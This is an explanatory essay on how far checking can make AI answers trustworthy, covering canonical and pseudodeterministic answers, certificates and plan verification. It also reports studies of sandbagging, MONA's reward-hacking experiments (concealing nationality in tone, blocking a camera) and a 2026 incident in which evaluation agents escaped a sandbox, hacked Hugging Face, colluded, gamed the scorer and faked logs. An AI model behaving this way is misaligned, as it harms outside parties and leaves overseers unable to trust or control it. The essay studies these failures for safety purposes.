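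### Demanding a canonical answer

If users know which difference between valid answers matters, they can add it to the checked condition. Otherwise, they can demand one canonical answer, such as the first in alphabetical order, so that the prover can't choose among the valid ones. Paul Christiano's 2010 post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* proposed a way to get answers from a hostile AI while leaving it no choice except whether to answer correctly, but he later added a note that the scheme doesn't work.

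The standard reduction from search to decision finds the alphabetically first answer one bit at a time. Take the formula "x₁ or x₂" again, with 1 for true and 0 for false. In alphabetical order the settings are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the last three make the formula true. The first question is whether any satisfying setting begins with 0, and the reply is yes. The second is whether any begins with 00, and the reply is no, so the first satisfying setting is 01. An n-bit answer takes n questions, plus one to establish that an answer exists. The formula determines every truthful reply, so a truthful responder cannot choose which answer is found.

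A prover can back up a "yes" by producing a suitable setting, but the user may have to take a "no" on trust. If the prover falsely says that no satisfying setting begins with 0, the user ends up with 10, which is valid but isn't the first. Confirming that an answer comes first means showing that no earlier one exists, and that claim may have no short certificate. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017) note in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* that nobody knows how to verify in polynomial time that a satisfying setting is the first.

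### Algorithms that repeat their answers

When the yes/no questions are easy enough, the user can answer them without a prover. Gat and Goldwasser (2011), in *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, used this to design randomised algorithms that give the same correct answer on nearly every run. Researchers now call these algorithms pseudodeterministic.

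One of their examples is finding a point where a polynomial is not zero. Picking points at random is quick but gives a different point each time. Their method fixes the variables one by one, giving each the smallest value that leaves a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere. For x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, setting x₁ = 0 leaves x₂, so the method keeps that value. Setting x₂ = 0 would give 0, so it sets x₂ = 1 and outputs (0, 1).

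The method tests whether a remaining polynomial is zero everywhere by evaluating it at random points. A polynomial of degree at most d that isn't zero everywhere gives 0 with probability at most d/|T| when each coordinate of the point is chosen at random from a set T. After a few tests, a mistake is very unlikely.

Gat and Goldwasser wanted these algorithms for people who don't trust one another. A group might need to agree on a number for a shared encryption system when nobody trusts anyone else's "random" choice. In volunteer computing, a project can send the same task to several strangers' computers and accept the result only if they all agree. This requires every computer that runs the task correctly to return the same answer. The project can then detect a dishonest volunteer who returns a different valid answer. Comparing answers is a much weaker check if all the computers run copies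 of one AI model, because the copies might all depart from the canonical answer in the same way.

Gat and Goldwasser prove that a search problem has a pseudodeterministic algorithm exactly when a deterministic program can solve it in polynomial time by asking yes/no questions that a randomised program can answer in polynomial time. So this approach can't help with a problem that only a much more powerful prover can solve.

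Even when finding some answer is easy, finding the same one every time can be hard. Testing random numbers is a quick way to find a prime between n and 2n. Gat and Goldwasser's main open problem was to find the same prime on every run in polynomial time. Chen, Lu and colleagues later did this for infinitely many input lengths, though not for all, in *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes*. *Pseudo-deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (2026) describes a problem where an ordinary randomised computer can easily find an answer, but to find the same answer every time it has to read exponentially more of the input than a quantum computer would.

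### Proving that an answer is the canonical one

For harder problems, the user needs a prover to show that its answer is canonical. One way is to use the counting protocol from the proof that IP = PSPACE to show that the number of earlier satisfying settings is 0. But the number of rounds grows with the size of the formula, and the prover may need to be able to solve any problem in PSPACE.

Goldwasser and colleagues studied pseudodeterministic interactive proofs with a fixed number of rounds, in which each solvable input x has a canonical answer s(x). An honest prover makes the checker output s(x) with probability at least 2/3. Whatever a dishonest prover does, the checker outputs s(x) or rejects with probability at least 2/3. Repetition can bring both probabilities close to 1. A dishonest prover still has one bit of choice, between giving the canonical answer and giving none.

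Goldwasser and colleagues show that a prover can be required to send one particular answer for graph isomorphism. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other, and the renaming is called an isomorphism. A ring of five vertices matches another such ring in ten ways, five rotations in each of two directions, so choosing among them would give the prover about 3.3 free bits. Their protocol requires the prover to send the first isomorphism in alphabetical order. The prover shows that no earlier one exists by proving that certain other pairs of graphs, built from the original two, are not isomorphic.

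A prover can use a simple test to show that two graphs are not isomorphic. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its vertex names and asks the prover which graph the shuffled copy came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the copy gives no clue, and the prover has to guess. Its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

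The same trick is unlikely to work for satisfiability or any other NP-complete problem. These are the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for one would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if an NP-complete problem had a pseudodeterministic proof with a fixed number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. The hierarchy is a sequence of classes built on top of NP, and most theorists expect each class to be larger than the one before.

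### Isolating one answer at random

The user can let chance pick the answer instead of fixing it in advance. In *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* (1986), Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed that satisfiability is just as hard, up to randomised reductions, when every formula has at most one solution. They concluded that the variation in the number of solutions, from none to exponentially many, does not explain why NP-complete problems are hard.

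Their method adds random constraints to a formula. Each one requires the number of true variables in a randomly chosen set to be even or odd, as decided by a coin toss. Each constraint eliminates about half of the satisfying settings, so ten constraints reduce 1,024 settings to one on average. The user usually doesn't know how many satisfying settings there are, so the number of constraints is also random.

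Every setting that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the original. If the original has n variables and at least one satisfying setting, the chance that the new formula has exactly one is at least of order 1/n. *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?* (Dell, Kabanets and colleagues, 2011) shows that an efficient method could raise this chance above 2/3 only if polynomial-size circuits could solve every problem in NP, which few theorists believe.

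When exactly one setting survives the random constraints, a prover that answers has no choice of what to send. But the user can't easily tell when this has happened, and most attempts may leave nothing to send even if the prover is honest. A dishonest prover can therefore regain some choice by refusing to answer. Suppose one valid answer in ten suits it, and the user keeps drawing new constraints until the prover produces something. The prover can claim to have found nothing until the constraints isolate an answer that suits it, which should take about ten successful isolations.

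### Unambiguous proofs

Even when there is only one canonical answer, the prover may still be able to choose which messages it sends in support of that answer. An unambiguous interactive proof removes this choice, because at each point only one reply leaves the prover more than a negligible chance of acceptance (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*).

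The counting protocol has this property. Suppose a prover truthfully claims that 3 settings make "x₁ or x₂" true. It should send the line X + 1, but it sends 3X instead, perhaps as a signal to somebody. The values of 3X at 0 and 1 are 0 and 3, which also add up to 3, so the line passes the first test. But modulo 101, the two lines meet only at X = 51. With probability 100/101 the checker picks another number, and the prover then has to defend a false claim even though its original claim was true.

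An unambiguous proof does not restrict which valid answer the prover chooses. It could establish that a three-colouring is valid while the choice of colouring still had 158 free bits. To remove the freedom in both the proof and the answer, the prover would have to give an unambiguous proof that its answer is the canonical one.

In the original work on IP = PSPACE, the prover's running time in these proofs could grow exponentially with the memory the computation used. Berger and colleagues reduce it to a polynomial multiple of the computation's running time. Their result covers computations that use polynomial memory and take up to n^O(√(log n / log log n)) steps, which is more than any fixed power of n but far less than 2ⁿ.

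### What a refusal means

When a system reports that it found no answer, there may be none, or the system may have missed one or withheld it. Soundness doesn't help distinguish these cases, because it concerns only answers the prover submits, and completeness doesn't guarantee that this particular prover tried.

Suppose a company asks an AI system to look for a way to break into its software. If the system produces one, the company can test it on a copy of the software. If the system reports nothing, the company would like to conclude that the software is safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a flaw exists, and the system finds existing flaws 90% of the time. If it always reports what it finds, the probability that the software has no flaw after a report of nothing is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If it withholds 30% of the flaws it finds, the probability drops to about 73%. The company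 can't calculate either number without knowing how good the search was and whether the system is honest.

The same is true in mathematics. OpenAI's model failed on thousands of the problems the company gave it, but we can't tell from those failures which conjectures are false and which were too hard for the model.

Asking several different systems helps because one accepted answer is enough, whichever system finds it. An answer stays hidden from the user only if every system that finds it withholds it. If no system returns an accepted answer, that is evidence, but not proof, that no answer exists, and the evidence is weak if the systems were trained similarly and so have similar blind spots.

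### Certificates that nothing was withheld

For some problems, a prover can also certify that no solution exists. An odd cycle proves that a graph has no valid two-colouring, so a program that produces an odd cycle in the graph can't be withholding a colouring.

Programs that solve satisfiability problems can often prove that a problem has no solution by printing a derivation of a contradiction. For example, suppose the four conditions are "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". If x were false, one of the first two would fail whatever y is, so x must be true. But the last two imply in the same way that x is false. So no setting satisfies all four, and a checker can confirm this by following the steps.

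But these derivations can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied ways of dividing whole numbers into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided this way, and a list of which number goes in which group takes less than a kilobyte. Their proof that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can't be divided this way took up about 200 terabytes. If every unsatisfiable formula had a certificate that was short and quick to check, then NP would equal coNP, the class of yes/no questions whose "no" answers have such certificates. Most theorists expect the two classes to differ.

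In linear programming, by contrast, short certificates always exist. A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a sum such as 3x + 2y, subject to limits on similar sums. Suppose a workshop earns $3 per lamp and $2 per vase. A lamp takes two hours to make and a vase takes one, and each uses one block of clay. The workshop has ten hours and seven blocks, so if it makes x lamps and y vases, the limits are 2x + y ≤ 10 and x + y ≤ 7. A system proposes three lamps and four vases, which earn $17. Adding the two limits gives 3x + 2y ≤ 17, which shows that the system isn't holding back a better plan.

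Here the certificate is the pair of multipliers 1 and 1, one for each limit, which mathematicians call a dual solution. Every linear program with a best value has multipliers that prove that value is the best. If no plan satisfies the limits, other multipliers can combine them into a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. If a problem requires whole numbers, there may be no multipliers that prove the best plan is the best, because its value can fall short of the bound that the multipliers prove. When several plans are equally good, the system still chooses among them.

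Occasionally a negative answer needs no certificate. Gat and Goldwasser know of no short proof that a polynomial is zero everywhere, but a user can become nearly certain of it by evaluating the polynomial at random points.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Language models can withhold answers they could give. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They worry about it mainly because developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, and a model that hid such an ability would look safer than it is.

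In the best-known experiments, the models had been told to underperform or given a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review, describes one study in which the prompt instructed a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. In another, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The model did worse with this warning than without it, and wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to underperform. These studies show that models can withhold answers selectively, but not how often they do so without such a prompt. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) is less sceptical of the earlier evidence and cites research in which some models underperformed strategically as part of "spontaneous scheming behaviours".

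Sandbagging is hard to detect from the answers alone. *Below-Chance Blindness* borrows a method that psychologists use to catch people who fake memory problems. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 10 or fewer is about 1 in 7,300, so a score that low suggests the person knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

A model can pass this test by underperforming in another way. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, when told to do badly, mostly favoured certain answer positions, choosing option E or F 58% of the time. An evaluator could notice that pattern, but a more capable model might spread its wrong answers evenly and aim for a believable score.

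Another approach is to compare a model's score with its full capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measures sandbagging this way, testing models first under ordinary conditions and then under conditions that might lead them to underperform. The comparison fails if the model already underperformed in the ordinary test, and *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that a model's true capability may be unknown.

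For that reason, the sandbagging test in *Propensities Please* uses transcripts as well as scores. The model reads that it has answered ten questions correctly so far, and that models with more than ten correct answers will have their capability for sabotage removed. A wrong answer counts as sandbagging only if a second language model reads the whole transcript, including the reasoning, and concludes that the first gave it on purpose. The test therefore depends on the model's written reasoning being an honest record of what it was doing.

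Evaluators who can alter the model can also try adding random noise to it. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites work in which researchers recovered hidden abilities this way. The noise can disrupt the underperformance more than the ability behind it. If the altered model then produces an answer that a sound checker accepts, the evaluators know that an answer existed, but not whether the original model withheld it or failed to find it.

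## Plans, programs and agents that act while searching

Checking a plan requires predicting what will happen when someone carries it out, so the check depends on how accurately the checker models the world. The argument from complexity theory assumes that the checked condition covers everything the user wants, which is harder to ensure for a plan than for a pair of factors. Programs and formal theorems have the same problem. The argument also assumes that the search itself did no harm. This can be false when the system is an agent, because agents take actions while they search, such as running commands or visiting websites.

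### Simulating a plan

In classical planning, the planner is given the starting situation and the exact effect of every action. A state records which conditions are true. Each action has preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and postconditions, which hold afterwards.

Suppose a hospital robot has to take medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. The plan is to pick up the medicine, open the door, go to the ward and put the medicine down. The checker starts from the initial state and takes the steps in order, confirming that each action's preconditions hold and then updating the state. "Go to the ward" requires an open door, so a plan that left out opening it would fail at that step. After four updates the medicine is in the ward, so the checker accepts the plan, whether a search program, a neural network or a nurse wrote it.

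Finding a plan can be much harder. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. This holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions.

Polynomial memory is enough because a program can split the problem in half. To decide whether a plan can get from state S to state T in N steps or fewer, the program tries every possible halfway state M. For each one, it checks whether a plan can get from S to M in N/2 steps and from M to T in N/2. It splits those checks in the same way until only single steps remain. With 30 conditions there are 2³⁰ states, about 1.07 billion, and a plan that never repeats a state has fewer steps than that. The program needs about 30 levels of halving, so it stores only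 about 30 halfway states at a time, though it may run for an extremely long time.

This procedure does not write down the plan, which can be too long for anyone to write down. Suppose 30 lamps stand in a row, all off. A lamp can be switched on only when every lamp to its right is on, and switching it on turns those lamps off. The goal is to have all 30 on. Only one move is possible at each point, and it adds one to the binary number that the lamps represent, so the only plan has 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 steps. With 100 lamps it would have about 10³⁰ steps. The plan is long because actions undo earlier progress. Bylander shows that if actions never make a condition false, the shortest plan has at most as many steps as there are conditions, and the problem is in NP.

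Because IP = PSPACE, a powerful enough prover could convince a fast checker that a plan for 100 lamps exists without listing its steps, but somebody who wants to turn the lamps on would still need those steps.

Short plans are much more like ordinary certificates. Haslum and Jonsson (1999), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, note that deciding whether a plan of polynomial length exists is NP-complete when information is complete. A short plan for a fully known world is therefore its own certificate, and a checker can verify it quickly by simulating it.

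### Unknown starting situations

Often the planner doesn't know the starting state. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) gives the example of a microprocessor at power-up, whose internal state is unknown and unobservable. In conformant planning, a single sequence of actions has to reach the goal from every possible starting state. If the actions have uncertain effects, the sequence has to work for every possible outcome too.

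With 30 unknown yes-or-no facts, there are 2³⁰ possible starting situations. A computer that simulates the plan a million times a second could test it from all of them in about 18 minutes. With 60 unknown facts, it would need about 36,500 years.

*Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) notes that checking a conformant plan remains hard even if its length is polynomial. A single starting situation where the plan fails is a short proof that it is bad, but there may be no equally short proof that a plan works from every starting situation. Suppose pressing a button starts a machine only if a certain formula about 30 unknown facts is true. To confirm that the one-step plan "press the button" always works, a checker has to confirm that the formula is true under all 2³⁰ settings of those facts. This is a coNP question, like showing that a formula has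 no satisfying setting.

Finding a conformant plan adds another layer of difficulty, because it requires deciding whether a single plan exists that works for every starting situation. *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021) cites a 2002 result by Turner that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when plans have polynomial length. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* reports that Turner put the general problem at the third level and a restricted class of planning domains at the second. The level therefore depends on which kinds of actions the domain allows.

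Without a limit on plan length, the problem is harder still. Haslum and Jonsson prove that it is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Their planner tracks the set of states it might be in. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ states and 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states, so five conditions give 32 states and about 4.3 billion sets. For short plans, they show that a checker can explore every possible execution one at a time in polynomial memory, though this may take exponential time.

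A user who can't try every starting situation can try a random sample. If a plan fails in 0.3% of starting situations, the chance that 1,000 random trials all succeed is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If all 1,000 succeed, that is good evidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. But 0.3% of 2³⁰ situations is about 3.2 million, and the robot might regularly face one of those. Haslum and Jonsson study cases where the planner doesn't know how likely each outcome is, so it isn't clear what a representative sample would be.

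Sometimes the planner can supply an argument that covers every case at once. Suppose the unknown facts are the positions of 30 switches, each with a separate "off" button, and the plan is to press all 30 buttons. The checker can mark each switch as on, off or unknown, and change the mark to "off" when the plan presses that switch's button. That takes 30 updates instead of a billion simulations. Haslum and Jonsson analyse descriptions of this kind, which work when each fact is either known or independent of the others, and the actions keep it that way. The statement "each button turns its switch off, whatever position it was in" is a certificate that the checker can confirm from the model, without finding out whether the planner used it to find the plan.

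### What the model leaves out

All these methods compare the plan with a model of the world. Suppose the hospital has two doors between the pharmacy and the ward, and one is a fire door. The model treats them alike, and the planner picks the fire door. The plan passes the check, but opening the door in the real hospital sets off an alarm. Running the simulation more carefully would not catch this, because the alarm isn't in the model.

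The planner's reasons could help here, because a language model may have information about fire doors that the planning model lacks. If the planner wrote "use the fire door, because the alarm will clear the corridor", the user would learn that the plan had an effect she hadn't modelled and that the planner was relying on it. If it wrote "go at 3 a.m., when the corridor is empty", she would learn that the plan depended on an unmodelled fact, which she could check with the night staff.

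An explanation can be useful in this way even if the planner made it up afterwards. The user can check whether the corridor is empty at 3 a.m. without knowing whether this affected the search. But an unfaithful explanation can leave something out. If the planner chose the fire door because of the alarm but wrote only that it was nearer, the user would get no warning. That would matter most if the planner had picked this plan from the valid ones to serve an undisclosed goal.

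A defender of the argument from complexity theory can reply that the user should add the missing facts to the condition being checked. Once she knows about the alarm, she can put it in the model and add "no alarm" to the goal. The checker will then reject the plan whatever the planner's reasons were, so she can ignore them again.

This is a good reply for facts that somebody has thought of, but the user has to learn about the alarm first. If she doesn't learn about it from the planner's reasons, she may not find out until it goes off. Adding facts also makes checking harder, since ten more unknown facts multiply the number of starting situations by 1,024. And some of her goals, such as not frightening the patients, are hard to express as conditions a program can test.

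The user could also make the model more pessimistic. Haslum and Jonsson suggest using uncertain effects for processes that are too complex to model exactly. She could specify that any door might set off an alarm, without knowing how the alarms are wired. Any plan that passes will then be safe with respect to alarms. But a pessimistic model also rejects good plans, and if every action might have any effect, no plan passes.

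### A design that nobody can follow

The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a harder case, in which an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or refuse it because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up much of what AI could do for them. Christiano also argues that competition keeps people from developing AI slowly, which would make refusing a greater disadvantage.

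It is sometimes reasonable to approve something without understanding how it works. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists explained its main mechanism in 1971. They could rely on it because they had seen its effects in many patients, and a bad reaction usually harmed one patient at a time.

Engineers could try to get similar evidence about the accelerator by building one section, or running the machine at low power, and comparing its behaviour with the AI's predictions. Successful predictions would support the argument even if nobody could follow it, but they would be much weaker evidence about faults that appear only at full power or after ten years of use. If such a fault could destroy the machine or hurt people nearby, the engineers might reasonably refuse.

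If the argument is a mathematical derivation, a proof checker might be able to verify it. The engineers would then know that the design works as long as the stated physical laws, material strengths and tolerances are right. They could read a list of assumptions instead of an argument they couldn't follow, but they would still need to know whether the list was complete. Someone who could follow the argument might notice, for example, that it doesn't cover what happens if the cooling fails.

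### Test-passing programs and misstated theorems

Suppose a programmer tests a program for sorting lists of numbers only by checking that its output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list will pass. Replacing the tests with a formal proof of the same condition would not help, because the empty-list program can be proved to meet it. The programmer has to add the condition that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

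Even tests that look reasonable can miss many errors, as Iyengar's fixed test suite did with GPT-4o's programs. Iyengar counted a program as correct if it passed a more thorough suite, but some that passed may still not do what their users need.

The same thing can happen in mathematics even if the proof checker is perfect. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. A correct formal version says:

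For every N, there is a p such that p > N, and p and p + 2 are both prime.

A careless version might say:

For every N, there is a p such that, if p > N, then p and p + 2 are both prime.

The careless version is trivial to prove. The prover can choose p = 3 for any N, because 3 and 5 are both prime. Lean's kernel would accept this argument, even though it proves nothing about large primes.

Mathematicians can guard against this by reading the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. The groups that accepted the Riemann and Yang–Mills results took this precaution. Mathematicians can also derive known consequences from the statement. The correct version of the twin prime conjecture immediately implies that there is a pair of twin primes above 1,000, but the careless version doesn't.

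How a system proved a theorem can also suggest that the theorem was misstated. If the system proves a famous conjecture in two lines, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the statement. A long proof is only weak evidence that the statement is right, because a misstated theorem can also be hard to prove.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

The gap between the tests and the purpose can grow if a model helps write the tests. Suppose it first writes tests for a program that detects primes, and then writes the program. If every test uses an even number above 2, a program that always prints "no" will pass even though each test is correct, because none of those numbers is prime.

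Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. A model gets a high reward by a strategy its designers wouldn't want, and at least two of its steps were needed to get that reward, though neither was enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it rewards each action partly for what happens later. In state sᵢ, the best action a is the one that maximises

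r(sᵢ, a) + E[Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ)],

where r is the reward, the sum runs over later steps j, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It removes the sum over later steps and replaces it with an overseer's forecast. The best action is now the one that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. A model trained this way can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

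For example, suppose an overseer scores varied tests at 0.9 and narrow ones at 0.8. The model's program then scores 0.5 if the tests are varied and 1.0 if they are narrow. With γ = 1, ordinary training favours the narrow tests, by 1.8 to 1.4. MONA favours the varied tests, by 0.9 to 0.8, because it ignores the later score when rewarding the test-writing step.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. But it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of that action, for example by making a bad idea look wise.

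They tested the method in three settings. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much they covered. On average over ten training runs with each method, the model given ordinary training learned to write overly simple tests and got high rewards, but its programs did badly on better-quality held-out tests. With MONA, the rewards were lower, but the programs did better on the held-out tests. Because the model was already too good at the problems, the researchers had to tell it at the start that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They think this subtly affected what it learned.

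In another setting, the same model reviewed loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, so the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. In one example, it wrote that a Welsh applicant's expenses left "a very low debt-to-income ratio" and that an otherwise identical English applicant had "very little disposable income".

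To show that nationality affected the decisions, the researchers changed it and left everything else the same. The ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same. A checker that read only the summaries would have missed nationality's effect. The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment, though. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone.

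The last setting was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera ended the episode when it detected this. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box so that it could score with both, but a MONA agent did not. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's forecasts, agents had to look further ahead to do the task well, which shows how much MONA depends on the overseer's judgement.

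That judgement also has to be independent of what happens. In the loan setting, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of letting a frozen model make the decision. The reward then depended on consequences again, and the model went back to encoding nationality.

MONA agents get less reward than ordinarily trained ones almost by definition. For the loan decisions this was desirable, because the extra reward came from using nationality. But MONA also rules out good strategies that people can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a mistake until they saw how well it worked. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would have had trouble learning it.

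MONA takes the cautious side of Christiano's dilemma by training agents only on plans that an overseer expects to be good. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend this for current systems, which they would rather monitor more. MONA also can't prevent single-step cheating, such as writing a program that recognises each test and prints the expected output.

### Harm done during the search

If a contestant breaks into the judge's office and copies the factors of 8051, multiplying 83 by 97 will still confirm the answer, but it won't reveal the break-in or repair the damage. The definition of soundness can leave out such actions because a prover in complexity theory only exchanges messages, whereas an AI agent with access to a computer can do much more.

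In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. An agent has to break into software set up for the test and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of success. A correct flag is a certificate, but it proves only that the agent has the right data. The evaluators wanted to know whether the agent could exploit the intended weakness in the software.

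According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), who helped carry out an outside investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol in his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

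OpenAI's technical report says that between 10 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters before OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July.

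The full investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, because nobody could break into the software through the specified weakness. Within hours, agents found a general way to produce the correct flags without completing the tasks.

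They did not stop there, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

A correct flag in this evaluation would therefore have been misleading about the agent's abilities, and it would not have shown that the agent had entered another company's servers. Examining how each agent got its flag could help, but the agents expected this, and many worked on ways to make their cheating look legitimate. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had faked the record of some of their actions, though only in small, easily noticed trials. Greenblatt reports that agents also altered some logs, but the investigators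 did not see them change the records used to produce the transcripts. So checking the search can be worthwhile, but the check is also fallible, and it needs records that the agent can't edit.

OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This left out earlier incidents during training and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. It also did not verify OpenAI's report, so the account of what the agents accessed comes mainly from the two companies involved.

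To know whether a search did harm, a user needs to know what the system did to the outside world, but not necessarily how it reasoned. If a program can only read a number and print its factors, the user can be fairly confident that its search harmed nobody, even without knowing how it works. OpenAI's isolated environment was supposed to provide that kind of assurance, but it contained software with unknown flaws, which the agents found.

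Reading an agent's reasoning can be a second line of defence. Some agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds. One called it "arguably unauthorized" but carried on, while others refused to take part. OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident, so it is weaker evidence about how well the system would catch a different kind of attack.

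OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A scorer that checks only for a correct flag cannot reward an agent for saying that a task is impossible, even when that is the right answer. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident.

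## Hidden objectives and deception

A certificate supports one answer, and the last premise of the argument from complexity theory is that the user infers nothing more from it. A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a system's outputs but that the system does not disclose. Such a goal is a property of the whole system, so a user could accept thousands of correct answers without learning anything about it.

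### Two policies with the same record

A policy is a rule that determines what a system outputs for each input. Suppose a pension fund uses a model to draw up staff timetables and recommend investments. The fund checks every timetable, but it won't know for decades whether the investment advice was good. Under policy A, the model answers every request as well as it can. Under policy B, it produces exactly the same timetables but recommends investments that benefit the company that built it.

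Let D be the record of checked timetables. Both policies produce D with the same probability, so Bayes' rule gives

P(B | D) / P(A | D) = [P(D | B) / P(D | A)] × [P(B) / P(A)] = P(B) / P(A).

If the fund starts out thinking A is nine times as likely as B, it should still think so after the checker has accepted a million timetables. A better checker would not help, because every timetable was right.

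A long, clean track record is still good evidence that a model is not generally careless, because a careless model would make mistakes in its timetables too. The argument applies to policies that differ only where nobody checks. Carelessness is rarely limited to unchecked work, but a system with a hidden objective may have a reason to behave well whenever somebody is checking.

The fund could make this harder by checking a random sample of all the model's answers, chosen after the model has given them. If B slants 2% of its answers and a check always reveals the slant, 200 random checks will catch it with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. But B might wait and slant only its answer about a single large investment, which a fund that checks 5% of answers would miss 95% of the time. The fund may also have no way to check investment advice, even a slow and expensive one.

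### If every output is checked

A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that the objective doesn't matter. If the fund uses the checked timetables and ignores the investment advice, policies A and B do the same for it. A hidden objective can affect the world only through what the system outputs or does. If every consequential output has to pass a sound check, the objective cannot affect the world, and the fund doesn't need to know which policy it has.

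This reply is right for a program that only factors numbers. For a system with wider uses, it holds only if every use has a sound check that covers everything the user wants. Otherwise, a hidden objective could still influence which valid answer the system gives, which answers it withholds, or what it does during the search.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) discusses the use of AI agents for AI safety research, an important area where such checks are missing. Much of this work is "fuzzy", meaning people have to judge it without a precise test. The paper argues that training pressure will concentrate the agents' mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. The agents may also make mistakes unlike those people make, and agents with the same weights and training data may share them. Even correct results could be combined into an overconfident safety assessment.

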